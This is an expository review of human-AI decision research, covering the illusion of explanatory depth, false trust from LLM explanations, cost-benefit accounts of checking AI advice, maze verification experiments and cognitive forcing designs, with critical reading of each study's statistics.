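Wolczynski and colleagues measured how expert the participants in the finance experiment believed they were, so the participants were not necessarily experts. Drawing on earlier research, Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people reject advice mainly because they believe they are experts. If they are right, people who wrongly think they are good at something should reject advice as experts do, but with worse results. Psychologists call the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their performance the *Dunning–Kruger effect*.

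*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) compared how people who overestimated their own performance and people who judged it accurately used AI advice. The 249 online participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four of every six questions. After six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct. Those who guessed too high had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of the cases where they first disagreed with it, compared with 53% among those who guessed correctly. The overestimators also got fewer questions right, 45% compared with 61%.

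He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance on AI. It could, but the way they formed the groups would produce much the same result even if overestimation had no effect on reliance. For example, two people might both estimate that they got four questions right. One accepts the AI's four correct answers and gets four right, while the other rejects two of them and gets two right. Both made the same estimate, but the second person counts as overestimating because rejecting correct advice lowered their score.

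Another result fits this alternative. When overestimators were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answers in only 27% of cases, compared with 41% for people who estimated accurately (not a significant difference) and 67% for people who underestimated themselves. If overestimators were simply too sure of themselves, they should have kept their answers more often.

The AI's explanations, which highlighted the passages that had most influenced its answer, made no significant difference to any of these groups. A tutorial seemed to have more effect. Participants worked through four questions and learned which of their answers were wrong and why. Afterwards, their estimates of their own scores became more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves went from 46% to 51% correct, while those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

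He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI. A simpler explanation may be luck, since people who score above their own estimates have often had a lucky set of six questions, and people who score below them an unlucky one. On the next six, both groups would tend to move back towards the average even without a tutorial. Comparing them with similar people who had no tutorial would show how much of the change was due to luck. Across all participants, the researchers found no significant difference in later scores with and without the tutorial.

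Researchers would avoid defining overconfidence by the outcome if they asked people to rate their own ability before they see any advice, and kept that rating separate from their score. He and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that comes closer to this, using a strategy game called the Diner's Dilemma. Players who considered themselves very familiar with the game expressed more trust in an AI assistant than other players did, but relied on it less.

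## Why can a clear explanation mislead?

People can overrate their understanding as well as their skill. They think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. For example, many of us would say we know how a zipper works, but would struggle to describe how the slider joins the two rows of teeth. An AI explanation can produce the same illusion. If it seems clear, readers may stop asking questions before they notice what it leaves out.

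### Zippers, snow and SHAP

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. After seeing examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts.

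One possible cause is that "How does this work?" can mean either "How do I use this?" or "What mechanism makes this work?" *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks the question while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. People who rate their understanding of a zipper may likewise be rating how well they can use one. Similarly, a refused loan applicant who learns that the model would have approved a smaller loan knows what to do, and may mistake that for knowing how the model decides.

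*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three experiments in which explaining one thing made people say they knew less about unrelated things. For example, people who had tried to explain how a zipper works said they knew less about how snow forms. These results challenge researchers' long-standing assumption that explaining something exposes the illusion of understanding by showing people the gaps in their knowledge of that thing. So if a bank asked loan officers to explain a model's decision in their own words, the officers might become more modest about their understanding without discovering which part of it was wrong.

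Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people reading AI explanations. They studied 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, who used a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values. The participants had no technical background and had to work out how a model behaved in general from explanations of single predictions. After the researchers examined their understanding, they felt they understood the model less well than before. In lending, for example, someone who reads three charts in which a missing credit history lowered the score may conclude that it counts equally against everyone, but in many models its effect depends on the applicant's other features.

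People may trust an explanation even if it has no content. In *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations, which look like real ones but give no information. For a loan decision, one might read "the model rejected this application because its analysis led to a rejection". Participants reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations. Some of people's trust in real explanations may therefore come just from being given an explanation.

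Both experiments are older than today's chatbots, which can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that easy access to explanations could strengthen the illusion, because people tend to count what they could look up or ask an AI about as something they already know. They may also mistake a shallow explanation from an authoritative source for a deep one. A conference poster by Aslanov (2025), *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, provides some early evidence that AI strengthens the illusion, reporting that interacting with ChatGPT magnified it.

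### Reading more into a chart than it contains

Readers can also draw false conclusions from an accurate explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants read about an imaginary home health system that used seven measurements, including glucose, age and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The system used either a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, or a decision tree, which follows a series of yes-or-no questions. Both models are simple enough to explain exactly, so participants' mistakes could not come from an inaccurate explanation.

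Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and disease:

- A *bar chart* ranked the measurements by their importance to the model overall.
- A *map* showed how one patient's prediction would change with two of the measurements while the other five stayed the same.
- A *counterfactual* gave a change in measurements that would have changed the patient's prediction.
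- The *whole model* appeared as an equation with a table of weights, or as a diagram of the tree.

Each explanation came with two statements, which participants had to mark as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one statement, so the right answer to the other was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled | Recognised that it did not settle the other |
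|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model. Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time. With three of the four explanations, participants did worse than that on the statements where the correct answer was "cannot infer". They chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four.

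Readers can draw both valid and invalid inferences from the same map. In one version, the model had predicted that a patient was at low risk, and the map covered the patient's glucose and BMI. One statement was that raising glucose to 150 and BMI to 40 would change the prediction to high risk. This is true, and anyone could check it by finding that point on the map. The other statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in this patient's result. The map doesn't support this, because the researchers had picked these two at random from the factors the model used, and the map contains no information about the other five. The statement may still seem to follow, since the map shows glucose and BMI changing the prediction.

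Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient is 40 years old, with a glucose level of 120 and a BMI of 34. One model ignores age. It adds twice the glucose level to five times the BMI, and predicts high risk at 500 points or more. The patient scores 410, and would score 500 with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 40. A second model uses the same sum but adds ten points for each year of age, and predicts high risk at 900 points or more. For a 40-year-old, age adds 400 points and the threshold is 400 points higher, so both models produce the same map, and nobody could tell from it which model had been used. But under the model that includes age, this patient will become high-risk at 49 even if nothing else changes.

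Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The best evidence is the comparison between the counterfactual and the map, because participants judged the same statement about BMI and glucose after each. They rated the counterfactual as harder to understand, but more of them saw that it couldn't settle whether the statement was true (39% against about 24% for the map, p < 0.001). They also rated it the least detailed of the four explanations, which may have reminded them that something was missing.

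The other comparisons give the conclusion less support. Participants rated the whole model as by far the hardest to understand, 2.3 points below the map on a seven-point scale, yet it misled about as many people as the map and the bar chart, with no statistically significant differences among the three. The unsettled statements for the bar chart and the whole model also differed from the one for the map, so some may have been more tempting than others.

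The pattern appeared when comparing types of explanation but not when comparing individual participants. Participants who scored higher on the statements that an explanation settled were not significantly better or worse at recognising the statements it left unsettled. More educated participants did slightly better on both. On the unsettled statements, the difference between someone who had finished only high school and someone with a graduate degree was about half a statement out of four. Self-rated knowledge of machine learning made no detectable difference, but only seven participants claimed even moderate knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether real expertise protects people from being misled.

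Confidence was a poor guide to who had read too much into an explanation. When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. But on statements it left open, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer", and this difference was significant for the bar chart and the whole model. The wording may partly explain this, since people might choose "cannot infer" because they are unsure of themselves. However, the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average.

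Xuan and colleagues doubt that adding a list of limitations to every explanation would stop explanations from misleading people, because the list of things an explanation doesn't show is practically endless. They suggest pairing explanations that cover each other's gaps, such as a map with a chart of overall importance, but they did not test this.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

Readers of the health explanations went wrong by adding their own conclusions. A language model can write those conclusions for them, and its arguments for a wrong answer can be as fluent as those for a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such arguments affect people who can follow them but usually can't check the answer themselves.

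The researchers gave 125 high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model from early 2025. They chose the problems so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment.

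The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text R1 generates before its final answer. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards, which gave one group reasons for the answer and the other reasons both for and against it.

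Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of the answers a person accepts that are actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust differs from overreliance, which is the share of wrong answers that a person accepts. For example, the group that saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Since there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the group's false trust was 54.2 ÷ (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%.

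| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided reasons for an answer persuade people to accept it whether or not it is correct, and increase false trust. Their figures don't really support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. Compared with that group, people who saw one-sided reasons accepted slightly more wrong answers and people who saw the trace did not, but both accepted many more right answers.

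Reasons for and against produced the lowest false trust and the fewest accepted wrong answers. This result is promising but weak, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for the difference between any two groups. The gap between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be due to chance, and Palod and colleagues report no significance test for it.

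False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If R1 had answered 90% of the problems correctly and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with reasons on both sides. The experiment is most relevant to problems that are hard for both the model and the user.

### Those who knew and those who didn't

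Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they correctly judged the AI's answer, with false trust in brackets.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might work it out | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% (29%) | 47% (51%) | 47% (54%) |
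| Reasoning trace | 64% (33%) | 62% (41%) | 59% (44%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79% (21%) | 52% (45%) | 57% (48%) |
| Reasons for | 77% (33%) | 61% (37%) | 51% (54%) |
| Reasons for and against | 62% (29%) | 64% (36%) | 57% (46%) |

People who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone or with a short summary. They could compare the AI's answer with their own, so an explanation had little to add, and arguments on both sides may have made them doubt correct answers. But these figures may come from very few judgements. For example, 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 13 would give 62% and 77%. Unlike the others, these participants also had to write down their own answer before they saw the AI's, so knowledge may not be the only reason they judged so well.

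People who thought they might be able to work out the solution did best with the explanation that gave reasons for and against. They may have known enough to tell a serious objection from a weak one. The summary helped them least of the four explanations, perhaps because it gave the conclusion without the steps where they could have spotted a mistake.

Palod and colleagues also recommend two-sided reasons for people who could not solve the problem, though in this group the full reasoning trace did slightly better on both measures. False trust was almost as high with reasons in favour of the answer as with no explanation.

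Participants' opinions of the explanations didn't match what they gained from them. In 83% of cases, they said that the reasons in favour of the answer had helped them see how the AI reached it, although a model that had played no part in solving the problem wrote those reasons. They said the same of the reasoning trace in 56.5% of cases, although it was the only one of these texts that R1 had generated while working towards its answer. Even a reasoning trace may not describe the model's real computation.

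When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Traces that made no sense to them apparently helped by making them doubt the answer. However, participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

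### Reading the evidence or the explanation

Participants in the exam experiment had nothing to compare the explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes an experiment in which participants did. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) first reported that experiment in January. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model from 2024, judged whether eight claims were true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. For each verdict, 208 online participants decided whether to use it or do more research, and all of them could click to open the two documents it was based on.

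One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model labelled this false, with 31% certainty. A third of the participants saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty. Another third saw an explanation of the verdict, which quoted a document saying that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. The rest saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which used the same sentence from the evidence both for and against the claim. That sentence denied that a professor had said windmills would "never generate" the energy invested in them, but the explanation quoted part of it without the denial, as if it supported the claim. Anyone who opened the document could see the mistake.

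After the task, participants rated ten statements about the system, such as whether it was competent and whether they would feel comfortable acting on its information. Sun calls the total *subjective reliance*, while Warren and colleagues call it trust. The total measures participants' attitudes rather than what they did. Subjective reliance tended to be lower among participants who more often said they had based their decisions on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29) and higher among those who more often said they had used the explanation (0.26).

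These correlations are small, and they don't show that reading evidence makes people more sceptical or that reading explanations makes them more trusting. Distrust may come first, as it did for the participant who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Or people may have opened the documents, found mistakes in the system's claims and then rated it lower. A general habit of checking things could also lead people both to read the evidence and to distrust the system.

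At least one of the related correlations must also be wrong. Across all participants, subjective reliance correlated positively with following the AI's advice (0.43), but the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative. The groups had nearly the same average scores, so combining them could not have reversed the correlation.

Participants agreed with the AI in 50% of the decisions where they said they had used the evidence, and in 64% of those where they hadn't. This comparison is weak because participants chose when to use the evidence. It also doesn't separate the AI's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones, so it can't show which kind participants rejected when they used the evidence.

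The effect of the explanations is easier to establish, because the researchers assigned them at random. Of the participants who saw no real explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty. So a written explanation led people to read less of the evidence, perhaps because it made them feel they had read enough. Even so, they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The rate was 35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. Most people in every group still opened at least one document per claim. But the documents were short and a click away, and people might check far less if they had to search a long report for the relevant passage.

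## When is an explanation worth the effort of checking?

People in the windmill experiment who had a written explanation may have read less of the evidence because they accepted what was on the screen out of habit, or because they felt that checking wasn't worth the effort. A designer needs to know which, because a habit has to be interrupted, while people who are weighing up the effort may check more if the explanation is quicker to check.

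### Habit or choice?

The idea that people accept advice out of habit comes from *dual-process theory*, pioneered by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). Fast thinking uses rules of thumb, one of which may be that anyone who gives a reason probably has a good one. In a well-known 1978 study, people were more willing to let someone use a photocopier if the request included the words "because I have to make copies", even though those words added no information. A loan officer may likewise assume that a model is competent because it provides a chart, and accept its answer without reading the chart.

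Vasconcelos and colleagues instead propose a *cost-benefit* account, drawn from behavioural economics. People compare the effort of checking with what a correct answer is worth to them, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. Habit alone would not explain why few people send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

The two accounts overlap, because people may weigh the effort without noticing. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, called the decision an "unconscious strategic choice". But the accounts lead to different predictions for an explanation that is tedious to check. It should still make people accept more wrong answers if they treat explanations as signs of competence, but it should change very little if they weigh the effort, because it saves them no work.

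### What a check is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the cost-benefit account works. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a correct decision is worth *b* to the user, and a wrong one is worth nothing. Checking costs *c* and always reveals the truth. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 0.8*b* on average, and checking is worth *b* − *c*. Checking therefore pays only if

c < 0.2b

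If an AI is right with probability *p*, checking its explanation is worth the effort when c < (1 − p)b. The table applies this condition to a loan officer whose time costs money.

| Situation | AI right | Value of a correct decision | Cost of checking | Most a check is worth | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | $50 | $15 | $10 | No |
| Explanation is easier to check | 80% | $50 | $5 | $10 | Yes |
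| Reward is higher | 80% | $100 | $15 | $20 | Yes |
| Officer knows lending well and checks faster | 80% | $50 | $8 | $10 | Yes |
| Explanation is easier to check, but AI is better | 95% | $50 | $5 | $2.50 | No |

The last row implies that a more accurate model can lead to more wrong decisions. With the 80% model and the easier explanation, the officer checks every file and gets every decision right. When the bank installs the 95% model, the officer stops checking and gets 5% of decisions wrong. This overreliance is sensible for the officer, who now gains $47.50 per file on average instead of $45, but it harms the applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, and the officer's calculation leaves out that harm.

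Subject knowledge also helps people decide which answers to check. Suppose a third of applicants are self-employed, and the model is right about 60% of them and 90% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. An officer who knows this would pay up to $20 to check a self-employed applicant's file but only $5 to check anyone else's. If a check costs $15, it is worth checking the self-employed applicants' files and accepting the model's answers for the rest.

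The least realistic part of the example is the assumption that a check always finds the truth. If the officer follows the result of a check that is right with probability *q*, the condition becomes c < (q − p)b. A check that is right 85% of the time is worth at most $2.50 with the 80% model. If the check is right less than 80% of the time, the officer would do better to accept the model's answers, even if checking were free.

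### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account in five online experiments with 731 people in total. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find which one the starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the path the AI had supposedly taken. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants got feedback on their answers during practice but not during the main task.

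**Study 1 varied the difficulty of the task.** The 340 participants worked on easy (10 by 10 grid), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50) mazes, with or without the path highlighted. People can solve an easy maze almost at a glance, so a highlighted path saves them little effort. On a hard maze, they can quickly check whether the highlighted path crosses any walls instead of doing a long search.

Study 2 varied the difficulty of the explanation. Another 170 people saw the path in words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it through the maze themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared them with the people who saw highlighted paths in Study 1.

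Study 3 made the AI's mistakes obvious. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue after the wall.

In Study 4, 114 people worked on hard mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other.

The paper compares conditions using estimates from a statistical model. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, since some are too large to be percentages, and the table converts them to odds ratios on that assumption. An *odds ratio* here is the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the first condition divided by the odds in the second. The last column converts each ratio to a rate of overreliance, assuming that people in the first condition accepted half of the wrong suggestions.

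| Study | First condition against second | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Overreliance in the second condition if it were 50% in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium against easy mazes, no explanation | 53 (13 to 240) | 2% |
| 1 | No explanation against highlighted path, easy mazes | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) | 46% |
| 1 | The same, medium mazes | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) | 29% |
| 1 | The same, hard mazes | 5.7 (2.4 to 16) | 15% |
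| 2 | Written against highlighted path, medium mazes | 5.1 (1.7 to 16) | 16% |
| 2 | The same, hard mazes | 5.1 (2.0 to 13) | 16% |
| 4 | 1 cent against 50 cents, hard mazes | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) | 28% |
| 4 | No explanation against highlighted path, hard mazes | 12 (5.6 to 29) | 8% |

On hard mazes, highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Study 4 repeated the overreliance result with new people. Written paths were neither better nor worse than no explanation. This counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, at least in mazes.

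In Study 3, the people who saw the blue warning accepted none of the wrong suggestions, an overreliance rate of 0%. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. That is plausible, but 15 people are too few to show that the true rate is zero. The new participants in Studies 2 and 3 also joined after the people they were compared with, so the comparisons weren't fully randomised.

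The payment result is the most direct evidence for the cost-benefit account, because the mazes and explanations stayed the same while the reward changed. But paying 50 times as much had a smaller effect than highlighting the path. An employer who wants people to catch an AI's mistakes might therefore do better to make the mistakes easier to see than to offer a bonus, though the payments tested were very small.

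**Study 5 measured how much people valued an explanation.** The 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for 50. If they took the explanation, the next offer was 25 credits, and if they refused it, 75. After five choices, the offer was close to the amount at which they valued both options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. On the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth just under 2 cents. Still, someone who planned to accept every suggestion would have had no reason to give up any credits for an explanation.

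The evidence that explanations help more as tasks get harder is weaker than the evidence that they help on hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a benefit on medium mazes but didn't find a clear one. They describe overreliance on easy mazes as the same with and without explanations, but the interval for the difference is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. The intervals for the three maze sizes also overlap, so the benefit may differ less between sizes than estimated.

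Before the maze studies, they had begun two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped both early because there seemed to be no large effect. They suspect that even the hard version, with five paragraphs, was too easy, since many people just skimmed for key words. They may be right, which would suggest that explanations save a worthwhile amount of effort only in some tasks.

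### Is a loan anything like a maze?

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. It compares the maze to a class of problems in computer science where finding a solution can take extremely long but checking one is quick. For example, it can be very hard to colour a network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

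Such an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, even if the AI is weaker than the person. Suppose an AI solves 60 of 100 mazes and a person would solve 70. If highlighted paths let the person spot all 40 wrong answers, and the person then solves 70% of those mazes unaided, the total is 60 + 28 = 88. This assumes that the mazes the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the others. A path through a wall shows only that the AI's reasoning failed, so the person still has to find the right exit.

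Most explanations that people meet at work don't allow such a complete check:

| Task and explanation | What the user can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a highlighted path | Whether the path crosses a wall | Nothing, if the path is clear |
| Factory inspection with a heatmap and a picture of a faultless product | Whether the highlighted part differs from the picture | Whether there is a defect elsewhere |
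| Chest X-ray with a heatmap | Whether there is a shadow in the highlighted region | Whether the shadow is a lesion |
| Loan application with a SHAP chart | Whether the credit history is really missing | Whether the applicant would repay |

The factory task is closest to the maze, and the factory workers used heatmaps to catch the AI's mistakes, while the radiologists did not. A diagnosis falls in between, because a doctor can sometimes confirm it with a biopsy, but that takes far more effort than looking at a heatmap. A loan is least like the maze because nobody can check, when the decision is made, whether the applicant will repay. Experiments with past loan files can hide this difficulty, since the researchers already know whether those applicants repaid.

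A SHAP chart describes the model, while a highlighted path is evidence about the maze. The path would prove that an exit was correct even if the AI had found the exit some other way, and these experiments used no real AI. Fok and Weld therefore consider it largely irrelevant, for a single decision, whether an explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning, though they accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the path as an explanation because it gives the steps that lead to the answer, but they acknowledge that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily show users whether a prediction is true.

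Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that explanations allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so without explanations. However, sorting the results required judgement. Fok and Weld classed written reasons for answers about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment but verifiable in another, where people could question the AI. They also sorted the experiments after the results were public, so knowing the outcomes could have influenced them.

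The verifiability argument helps explain a result that seems to contradict the maze findings. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. In a maze, a highlighted path can be enough to rule out a wrong answer, even if the reader doesn't know which exit is right. To check a feature chart, the reader must already be able to judge whether a missing credit history matters in this case, and fewer people can do that when the decision is hard. The effort of checking therefore depends on whether the explanation supplies the proof or the reader has to work it out from their own knowledge.

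Explanations have reduced overreliance in proofreading as well as in mazes. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar using suggestions that were sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions when they saw a full explanation than when they saw part of one or none.

### Explanations that cite the clues

Trivia questions let people check an AI's reasons against a text already in front of them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams, with help from 16 AI systems. The systems were built on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o. In one part of the game, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, before giving a final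 answer.

The team was asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table and said nitrogen. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept its answer. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check that the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen.

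Across the tournaments, teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and even choosing the better of the two on every question with hindsight would have given 77.6%. When explanations cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one.

This fits the verifiability argument but doesn't show that the citations caused the switching. Nobody assigned explanations at random, and an AI that answers correctly will usually have better clues to cite. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that the AI systems with better explanations may also have had easier questions.

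Players seldom mentioned the explanations. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Teams cited an explanation in only 4.4% of decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between AIs and 35.0% for their own knowledge. Players may have used explanations without saying so. But it takes almost no effort to see that two systems agree, so the cost-benefit account can explain why teams used this check most.

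An easy check can also mislead. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Quotations may mislead in a similar way. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotes, but whether an AI was right depended more on how well its explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. A quotation helps people who compare it with the source. In trivia, the source is a short question they have just heard, but in the windmill experiment it was in a separate document.

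### Easy to read or easy to check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information is available. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments on it, with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations alone are often not enough to reduce it, and that getting users to check is the most promising remedy. They also report from earlier research that people trust a system too much when its work is hard to verify, and that a more accurate system can make them less critical. The cost-benefit account would predict both findings, but checking a more accurate system less isn't always a bias, as the officer with the 95% model shows.

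In one experiment in the review, 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose between job candidates. Those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, although careful people may simply do both. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision didn't. The warning lowers the accuracy people expect from the AI, so it should make checking seem more worthwhile. Stressing responsibility should do the same by making it more important to be right. That it didn't increase checking is a problem for the cost-benefit account, unless people didn't expect a mistake to have consequences for them.

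In another experiment, 40 university students evaluated loans with an AI's help, and those who also received information about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. The study was small, but it suggests that people can learn enough to check an AI without years of experience in the subject.

Romeo and Conti describe a tension between simple and detailed explanations. Complex ones overloaded people in one hiring experiment, while very simple ones misled psychiatrists most in another experiment. This may be partly because an explanation that is easy to read can still be hard to check. When the job dashboard showed a single matching score for a candidate, people checked less than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were no worse. A single score is quick to read, but people can't compare it with anything in the candidate's file.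 In another experiment, radiologists appeared to use heatmaps as a shortcut, focusing on the highlighted areas and neglecting the rest of the image.

Romeo and Conti also contrast the maze experiments, where easier explanations reduced overreliance, with research in which *cognitive forcing* (making people think before they can accept advice) reduced it by demanding more effort. Both results are compatible with the cost-benefit account, since a highlighted path makes checking easier and cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking.

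## Can an interface make people think harder, and whom does that help?

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine. Many misdiagnoses happen because doctors settle on an answer too early, not because they lack knowledge, so clinicians have tried checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that make a doctor rule out an alternative first. Unlike a course on bias, these measures take effect at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice, starting from the dual-process view that people accept advice largely out of habit.

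They tested three designs:

- *Advice on request*: the AI's suggestion and explanation stay hidden until the user clicks a button.
- *Own answer first*: the user decides alone, then sees the suggestion and explanation and can change the answer.
- *A wait*: a message says for 30 seconds that the AI is processing the image, and then the suggestion and explanation appear. The hope is that the user will think of an answer in the meantime.

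A bank could easily add any of these to its lending software, but they take time. A loan officer who handles 60 files a day would spend half an hour of that day waiting.

### Finding the carbohydrates

The experiment had 199 online participants in the United States. Each question showed a photograph of a meal, and participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They had about ten options for the ingredient to remove and about ten for its replacement, so someone guessing would find the main carbohydrate source about 10% of the time and make the best swap about 1% of the time.

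A simulated AI answered 75% of the questions correctly. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised in the photograph and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for four possible replacements. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the main carbohydrate source and suggested replacing something else. A user could catch this by comparing the list with the photograph.

The table combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. It also combines two ordinary designs that showed the explanation immediately, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. People without AI answered the same questions.

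| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
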